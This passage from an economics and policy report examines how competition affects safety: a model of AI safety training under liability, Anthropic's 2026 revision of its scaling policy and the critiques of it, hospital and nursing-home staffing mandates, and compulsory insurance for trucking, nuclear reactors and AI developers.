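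More competitors can still make each agency's chatbot less safe. Suppose the agencies' services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and *β* is 1. If two agencies each reach a safety level of 100, the level that maximises their joint profit is 87. With five agencies, each reaches 83, and the joint-profit level is 54. The gap between the two levels widens, but each chatbot is less safe because an agency with fewer sales gains less from a lower cost per sale. The joint-profit level also leaves out harm to customers that the agencies do not pay for, so a safety level above it may still be too low for the public.

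Tsoy finds that the provider may spend too little on safety, because its training makes the AI model safer for every agency but it can recover only part of that benefit through its fees. In the basic economic model, the provider is not liable for accidents. If a regulator moved some of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider would charge them higher fees, and safety would not change.

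Tsoy's model assumes that AI gives firms only a small cost advantage, never enough to drive a competitor out of the market. This is the most important assumption for incumbents. The model also assumes that all firms are alike and can use the AI. It therefore leaves out the cost shock, in which one firm gains a large advantage that another cannot match. It also excludes catastrophic accidents.

### Who pays for a failure

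Tsoy's result is the opposite of the usual race-to-the-bottom argument, in which a careful firm loses business to a careless one and must then lower its own standards. The difference arises because the firm that uses the AI pays for its accidents. If *b* is zero in the formula, a firm gains nothing from safety training and does none, however many competitors it has. If the firm pays a quarter of the accident costs that training could prevent and *β* is 1, it does half as much training as it would if it paid them all.

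For example, a company might consider a month of safety tests before it launches a product. The tests would cut the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%, and an accident would do $1 billion of harm. The company would lose $6 million of profit to rivals during the delay.

- If it would have to pay for all the harm, the tests save it 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million, and it runs them.
- If it could lose at most $200 million, the tests save it only $4 million, and it launches at once.
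- If it had no rivals and its customers would wait, it would lose nothing by testing and would run the tests in either case.

Competition therefore makes the company less safe only when the accident would cost it less than $300 million. Losing customers to a rival after an accident adds to that cost, so competition can also make the company more careful.

The evidence from other industries broadly fits. Reactors sold to companies that bore the full cost of a shutdown did not become less safe on the available measures. Amazon, which loses sales whenever its site fails, tightened its review rules within days of its outages. Railtrack, which did not have to pay for a cracked rail until it broke, left a cracked rail in place near Hatfield.

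The worst accidents that AI developers worry about, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, could do far more harm than any developer could pay for. Compulsory insurance might shift some of that cost onto developers. Without it, the example suggests that competition will weaken precautions against these accidents in particular.

### Anthropic's commitments about its competitors

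Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks offers a partial test. Anthropic first published it in September 2023, promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of what others do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, from what it recommends for the whole industry.

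Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, makes three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
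| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

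None of these commits Anthropic to delay when it is in a close race with a careless competitor, which is the situation that worries people who fear a race to the bottom. The policy says that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, a point Anthropic clarified in April, but this is much weaker than a promise to pause.

Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on all developers. If one stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the policy argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) added practical reasons:

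- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out.
- The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on AI safety had been slow.
- Some of the safeguards that the old policy would have required for more powerful models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

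Anthropic also said the old policy had partly worked. It had pushed the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months.

OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend on competitors. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, so the competitor's safeguards determine the lower limit for OpenAI's.

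### The critics and an independent analysis

Critics of Anthropic's change say that the company let people believe its promise was binding and then withdrew it, so its new promises deserve less trust. Williams and Freund share some of these concerns in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research group GovAI. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks, because they doubt that a report admitting to high risk would bring the scrutiny, and perhaps regulation, that breaking a public promise to pause would have brought. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs and cite Anthropic as an excuse.

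Williams and Freund nevertheless became more favourable as they studied the new policy. The old promise was less firm than it looked, because from the second version on, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent ones. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive requirements. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

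Williams and Freund think Anthropic's new public reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, partly make up for the loss. But Anthropic largely writes and judges these reports itself, and the policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances. Williams and Freund also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation that would bind everyone.

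The episode is evidence that competition can weaken a developer's promises, but not that it has weakened safeguards already in use, because Anthropic kept those. The clearest loss is security against theft by hostile states, which Anthropic had planned as a future requirement and now only recommends to the industry. However, the commitment to match better safeguards could lead competitors to improve together, although it applies only where matching takes few resources.

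Anthropic was under pressure to keep pace with rivals and hold its market position, not to match a rival's lower costs. It said it had introduced its current safeguards at reasonable cost but risked falling behind while it worked on stronger ones. An airline short of money can recover its safety margin when profits return, but a developer cannot use extra money to recover the months it spent waiting. Anthropic also changed its policy before the pressure had fully arrived. It wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while others raced ahead, had not yet occurred but was likely enough to prepare for. Northeast Utilities had likewise cut costs at its reactors before it faced competition.

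## Minimum staffing and compulsory insurance

A company can drop its own safety promises under competitive pressure, so governments have often made precautions compulsory. Minimum staffing rules set how many people must be on duty. Compulsory insurance lets the firm choose its precautions but makes it pay in advance for the risk it creates.

### California's hospital nurse ratios

In the 1980s and 1990s, American health insurers turned to *managed care*, in which the insurer bargains over prices and limits the treatment it will pay for. For hospitals, this was much like a fall in the market price. According to *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?* (Raja, 2023), critics said that hospitals responded by cutting nurses while their patients were getting sicker. The California Nurses Association, the state's main nurses' union, campaigned for a legal minimum for nurse staffing. One bill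 died in committee, voters rejected a ballot measure, and the governor vetoed a second bill.

His successor signed a new law in October 1999. According to its text, "staffing changes implemented in response to managed care" were endangering patients. The law required the state health department to set a minimum number of nurses for each type of hospital unit, and the first ratios took effect in January 2004. On general medical and surgical wards, a nurse could have at most six patients, and from 2005 at most five. The limits were four on children's wards and three in labour and delivery. Intensive care had had a limit of two since the 1970s.

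Until 2020 the law set no fines for breaking the nurse-to-patient ratios, and a hospital that broke them only had to write a plan to correct the problem. Hospitals mostly complied anyway. Only seven of the 212 that Raja studied had too few nurses on average in 2006. The ratios are much easier to check than truck drivers' hours because any nurse on the ward can count the patients. The unions also encouraged their members to report violations.

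A staffing minimum does not raise staffing at firms that already exceed it. Massachusetts limited intensive-care nurses to two patients each, but its hospitals already averaged about 1.4 patients per nurse, and their staffing then rose no faster than in other states.

### Whether more nurses saved lives

Surgical patients were less likely to die in hospitals where nurses had fewer patients. Aiken, Sloane and colleagues (2010) surveyed 22,336 hospital nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania in 2006 for *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States*. Nurses on medical and surgical wards had an average of 4.8 patients in California, 6.8 in New Jersey and 6.5 in Pennsylvania. In the records of 1.1 million surgical patients, each extra patient per nurse was associated with 13% higher odds of death within 30 days in California, 10% in New Jersey and 6% in Pennsylvania.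 The researchers estimated that California's staffing levels would have prevented 222 of 1,598 surgical deaths in New Jersey and 264 of 2,479 in Pennsylvania.

The survey covered a single year, and Aiken and colleagues acknowledged that it could not establish cause. A hospital with plenty of nurses may also have better equipment and managers, which would save lives too.

In *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes*, Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2010) avoided much of this problem by following hospitals over time. The law required large changes at hospitals with few nurses and none at those that already complied. They measured safety by *failure to rescue*, the share of patients with a serious complication, such as pneumonia or sepsis, who died.

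| Patients per nurse before the ratios | Hospitals | Patients per nurse, 2000–02 | Patients per nurse, 2005–06 | Failure to rescue, 2000–02 | Failure to rescue, 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 | 53 | 7.06 | 4.71 | 17.7% | 15.5% |
| 5 to 6 | 94 | 5.43 | 4.27 | 17.1% | 13.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 96 | 4.57 | 3.90 | 16.8% | 12.9% |
| 4 or fewer | 51 | 3.44 | 3.45 | 16.0% | 12.7% |

Staffing improved most where it had been worst. Failure to rescue fell everywhere, but it fell least in the hospitals that had added the most nurses. Aiken and colleagues found that each extra patient per nurse raised the odds of failure to rescue by 15% in California. If nurse numbers alone caused that difference, the hospitals in the top row should have improved by about four percentage points more than those in the bottom row, but they improved by about one point less. The two studies measured failure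 to rescue differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that well-staffed hospitals owe much of their advantage to something besides the number of nurses. Cook and colleagues suggested that extra nurses may help only in combination with other good practices.

Raja found a modest benefit by following hospitals for longer and using another measure. Among hospitals that had been below the minimum, the law added 58 minutes of nursing per patient per day, more than a third of it from vocational nurses, who have less training. Heart attack patients' stays were 5% shorter, and they were no more likely to return within 30 days, which suggests that they recovered faster rather than being discharged too early. Their stays were 2.6% shorter in the first year and 6.9% shorter after three years. Many of the new nurses were young, so care may have improved as they gained experience.

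Deaths in hospital did not change in Raja's study either. Raja argues that deaths are a poor test of staffing on ordinary wards because most happen in intensive care, where the ratios had not changed. This is plausible, but it also means that supporters of the ratios cannot cite lives saved as evidence. There is strong evidence that the law increased nursing time, but the evidence that it made patients safer is mostly that their stays were shorter.

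### Fewer beds and more closures

Wage costs per patient day on these wards rose 9% at the affected hospitals, which responded by closing an average of 16 beds, or 14% of the total. Only a little over half of their beds had been in use, so most patients probably noticed nothing. But spare beds are also a safety margin, needed in epidemics, so to some extent the law replaced one margin with another.

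California's staffing law may also have reduced other help on the ward. In the survey by Aiken and colleagues, about a third of Californian nurses reported less use of unlicensed staff since the law, and 27% reported fewer support services such as cleaning. Raja's accounting data showed only limited cuts of this kind.

*California's Minimum Nurse-Staffing Law and its Impact on Hospital Closure, Service Mix* compared Californian hospitals with similar ones elsewhere and found that after the law passed, the Californian hospitals were 2.25 times as likely to close in any given period, and their emergency departments were 2.84 times as likely to close. Hospitals that had employed few nurses were the most affected. Patients who must travel further to an emergency department may be worse off, and studies of ward staffing do not count that harm. Raja's sample, for instance, includes only hospitals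 that stayed open throughout.

It is also unclear how many nurses the law added across the state. *The Labor Market Effects of California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Law* (2013) confirmed that ratios rose on medical and surgical wards, but found in national surveys that the law did not change the total number of registered nurses in California's hospitals or the hours they worked. Hospitals may have met the ratios partly by moving nurses from other units. Raja disagrees and points to a surge of newly licensed nurses in California at the time.

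### The federal rule for nursing homes

In May 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, set the first national staffing minimum for nursing homes. The rule, which never took full effect, required a registered nurse on site at all times and at least 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides. A home with 100 residents would have needed 348 hours a day, or about 44 eight-hour shifts.

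According to CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), federal judges in Texas and Iowa struck down the staffing minimums for nursing homes in 2025, and that July Congress barred the agency from enforcing them until 30 September 2034. CMS then went further than Congress required and repealed them, effective 2 February 2026. Homes again need a registered nurse for only eight consecutive hours a day, as they did before the minimums.

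CMS argued that a single national minimum did not account for differences in nurse supply and could force rural and tribal homes to close. The rise in hospital closures in California makes this concern credible. Werner replied in a formal comment, *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long Term Care Facilities*, that research shows staffing minimums save lives and that no research shows they harm nursing homes.

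Supporters of the rule say it would have saved about 13,000 lives a year. The figure comes from a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren in which Werner and Coe (2024) estimated the effect of enforcing the rule on homes that were out of compliance for at least six months of the year. McKnight's, a trade publication, reported that they extrapolated from a study of deaths in California nursing homes. The true number could be much lower if homes elsewhere responded differently or did not comply.

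Compliance is a problem. In 2018 California raised its nursing home minimum from 3.2 to 3.5 hours. Bowblis and Brunt (2024), in *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*, compared California homes with those in neighbouring states and found that staffing rose by 4.8%. About 90% of homes met the new overall minimum, but only about 70% met a separate minimum for aides.

The dispute continued through 2026. Open Minds' *18 States Urge CMS To Reinstate Targeted Nursing Home Staffing Mandate* reported that 18 state attorneys general had asked for minimums only at certain for-profit homes. The Senate Finance Committee Minority Staff's partisan report *Republicans' Plot Against Nursing Home Residents and Families* (2026) linked the repeal to political donations by nursing-home executives and promoted a Democratic bill that would require a nurse on site at all times. In October CMS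 (2026) announced a $275 million programme that repays up to $40,000 of student loans for nurses who work in nursing homes. The programme addresses the shortage of nurses, but a home under financial pressure may still choose to employ fewer.

### How a premium can replace the missing incentive

A staffing minimum suits work whose safety depends on the number of people present. Where a firm can reduce its safety margins in many ways, lawmakers can instead require it to carry insurance for the harm it might cause.

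After its rival automates, the hypothetical firm from the first section cuts its safety spending, because this saves $4 million a year and its owners can lose only $140 million in an accident. The cut raises the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 3%, and an accident would do $300 million of harm.

Now suppose the law requires the firm to insure the full 300, and the insurer sees what the firm spends on safety. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, the premium is 1% of 300, or 3 a year. If the firm makes the cut, the premium rises to 3% of 300, or 9. The cut would save 4 but add 6 to the premium, so the firm keeps its safety margin.

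The firm still loses at least 4 a year. It must automate, raise its prices or close, and it can raise its prices only if customers will not go to the rival. The insurance therefore protects the people the firm might injure, but it may not save the firm. California's ratios likewise protect patients but may not save the hospital, and some hospitals did not survive them.

Insurance gives the firm more choice in how it controls risk than a safety floor does. If new sensors costing 3 a year kept the risk at 1%, the firm could use them to replace its old safety programme, which costs 6 a year, and its premium would not change. A floor that required the old spending would prevent the switch.

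But if the insurer does not notice the cut, insurance makes safety worse. The premium stays at 3, the firm saves 4, and the insurer pays for any accident. Even the healthy firm from the first section, which kept its margin because an accident would have cost its owners 220, would now cut it. Economists call this weakening of care *moral hazard*.

Suppose the insurer notices such a cut with probability *q*. The premium then rises by 6*q* on average, so the cut is worthwhile only if *q* is below two-thirds. A deductible, the part of any loss that the policyholder pays, lowers this threshold. If the firm had to pay the first 100 of any damage, the extra risk would cost it 2 directly and 4*q* through the premium, and the insurer would need to notice only half of such cuts to deter them.

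### Truck insurance and inflation

American trucking shows how inflation can reduce the real value of a fixed insurance requirement. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 required carriers to insure against the injuries and damage they cause. Congress wanted the requirement both to compensate victims and to give carriers a reason to run safe trucks. The minimum became $750,000 for ordinary freight and $5 million for the most dangerous materials.

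The $750,000 insurance minimum was still in force in 2025, but inflation had cut its real value by about two-thirds since the mid-1980s. It would have had to rise to about $2.2 million to keep up. Many freight brokers insist on $1 million, which is also well below the original value.

A low insurance limit weakens carriers' incentive to prevent crashes and reduces compensation for victims. The Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it evaluates safety rules. If an insurer pays at most $750,000, the premium it charges a carrier with few assets will reflect less than 6% of the harm in a fatal crash. Otherwise, insurers can price trucking risk easily, because crashes are common enough to show which carriers are dangerous. Like minimum pay for drivers, an insurance minimum applies to every competitor, but it does not shut out drivers who charge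 less.

### Nuclear accident insurance

Nuclear accidents are so rare that insurers have little experience with them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor owners to insure against harm to the public. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) described how the Act worked after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Private insurers covered the first $160 million. If the harm was greater, every reactor operator in the country paid an equal share of up to $5 million, which added about $500 million. Above that total, the Act relieved the owner, the builders and the suppliers of liability.

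The private insurers rated each reactor's risk on its radiation exposure, its record with regulators, significant events, and the condition of its containment. The rating could lower the premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. The average premium was about $800,000 a year, so the premiums of the best and worst reactors differed by about $400,000 a year. Even after adjusting for inflation, this is less than a large reactor loses in one day of shutdown, based on Davis and Wolfram's figures. The premium probably added little to the incentive to operate safely that shutdown losses already gave, and utilities could usually pass it on to their customers.

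A careless operator owed as much in shared payments as a careful one. Dubin and Rothwell modelled how soon a company would adopt the control-room displays and emergency procedures that regulators ordered after Three Mile Island. They assumed these changes would cut the yearly risk of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%.

| Largest payment per reactor | Discount for installing the system | Effect on installation |
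|---|---|---|
| $5 million | None | After 3.81 years |
| $5 million | 30% | About two months sooner |
| $65 million | None | After 3.58 years |
| $65 million | 30% | After 1.65 years |

In a model of rational companies whose customers bear none of the payment, a larger payment alone made little difference. Tying the payment to safety halved the delay, but only when the payment was large. Nobody has measured this response at real reactors.

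Congress has since raised the limits, and the shared payment, unlike the truckers' minimum, rises with inflation. By 2024 the private insurance was $500 million per site and the maximum shared payment was about $158 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Japan's government has estimated the cost of compensation and clean-up outside the Fukushima station at several times that amount.

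### Compulsory insurance for AI developers

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes applying the nuclear precedent to developers of the most capable AI models. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but research groups funded the article.

Trout accepts that insurance often fails to reduce harm. Insurers have underpriced risk to win customers, failed to coordinate, and coached customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. In other cases they have audited firms, enforced private safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. Insurance reduces harm when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard it creates.

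Insurance can make firms more careful only if they otherwise have too little reason to be. They may be unable to pay for the harm, expect a government bailout, be racing rivals for customers, or be overconfident. Trout finds that insurers have little to correct when a faulty product harms the firm's own customers, because the firm loses sales. Tsoy's model gives a similar result. The case for insurance is strongest for catastrophes that harm outsiders.

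Insurers must also be able and willing to act on the risk. Trout thinks this is unlikely to happen by default for AI, because ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophes. Trout proposes a legal requirement that applies only to a few major developers and covers only catastrophic harm. One specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally a *mutual*, which its policyholders own. Developers could not use a *captive*, an insurer that a company sets up to insure only itself, because the company would still be carrying its own risk. Trout argues against a broad requirement with low limits, which would mostly cover routine losses.

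### Whether insurers could do the job

Nobody has data on AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Nuclear insurers set premiums with little data, but those premiums may have been far from the true risk. Dubin and Rothwell calculated that the average premium implied a chance of a serious accident at least thirty times higher than the regulator's estimate, unless the insurers' costs were very high.

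An insurer can give a firm the right incentive without knowing the exact risk, but underestimating the risk does more damage than overestimating it. If the invented firm's insurer thought every accident was half as likely as it was, the safety cut would raise the premium by only 3, and the firm would make the cut. If the insurer thought accidents were twice as likely, the premium would rise by 12. Competition between insurers makes underestimates more likely, since a firm will choose the insurer that charges least. This supports Trout's case for a single insurer, though a single insurer would have no rivals whose prices could reveal its errors.

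Monitoring is the weakest part of the proposal. An insurer that missed more than a third of safety cuts would fail to deter the hypothetical firm, and AI safety work is harder to inspect than a factory. Developers release new models often, and much of the evidence about the models' risks comes from the developers' own reports. Members of a mutual would have reason to monitor one another, since each would pay for the others' accidents. But they would also be competitors, reluctant to reveal their methods, and they might agree to be lenient with everyone. The insurer would need the right to inspect models before release and to raise premiums immediately. It would also have to compete with developers to hire experts.

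Some harms are too large for any insurer. Insurance does not have to cover all the harm to change a firm's decision, however. The company in the previous section's example would delay its launch for safety tests, which cut the chance of an accident by two percentage points, if an accident would cost it at least $300 million. Cover of that amount would therefore be enough. More generally:

cover needed = profit lost by taking the precaution ÷ reduction in the probability of an accident

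If the delay cost $200 million, the company would need $10 billion of cover, less than the nuclear industry has. If the tests cut the chance of an accident by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would need $200 billion. Compulsory insurance could make cheap or very effective precautions worthwhile for the company, but not long delays that slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe. If an accident were bad enough to destroy the insurer as well, the premium would not reflect the additional harm.

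Another objection, which Trout discusses, is that lawmakers might treat insurance as a substitute for direct regulation. Reactor owners are subject to both. An insurer can raise its price or refuse cover, but it cannot inspect a company that is not legally required to buy insurance. Unless its contract allows it, an insurer also cannot require advance review of staff cuts, as Britain's nuclear regulator does, or restore an old inspection schedule, as the American railway waiver does. The nuclear precedent is also risky because Congress relieved reactor owners of liability above the insured limit. If AI developers obtained the same relief, those with more assets than the limit would have less to lose from a catastrophe than they do now.
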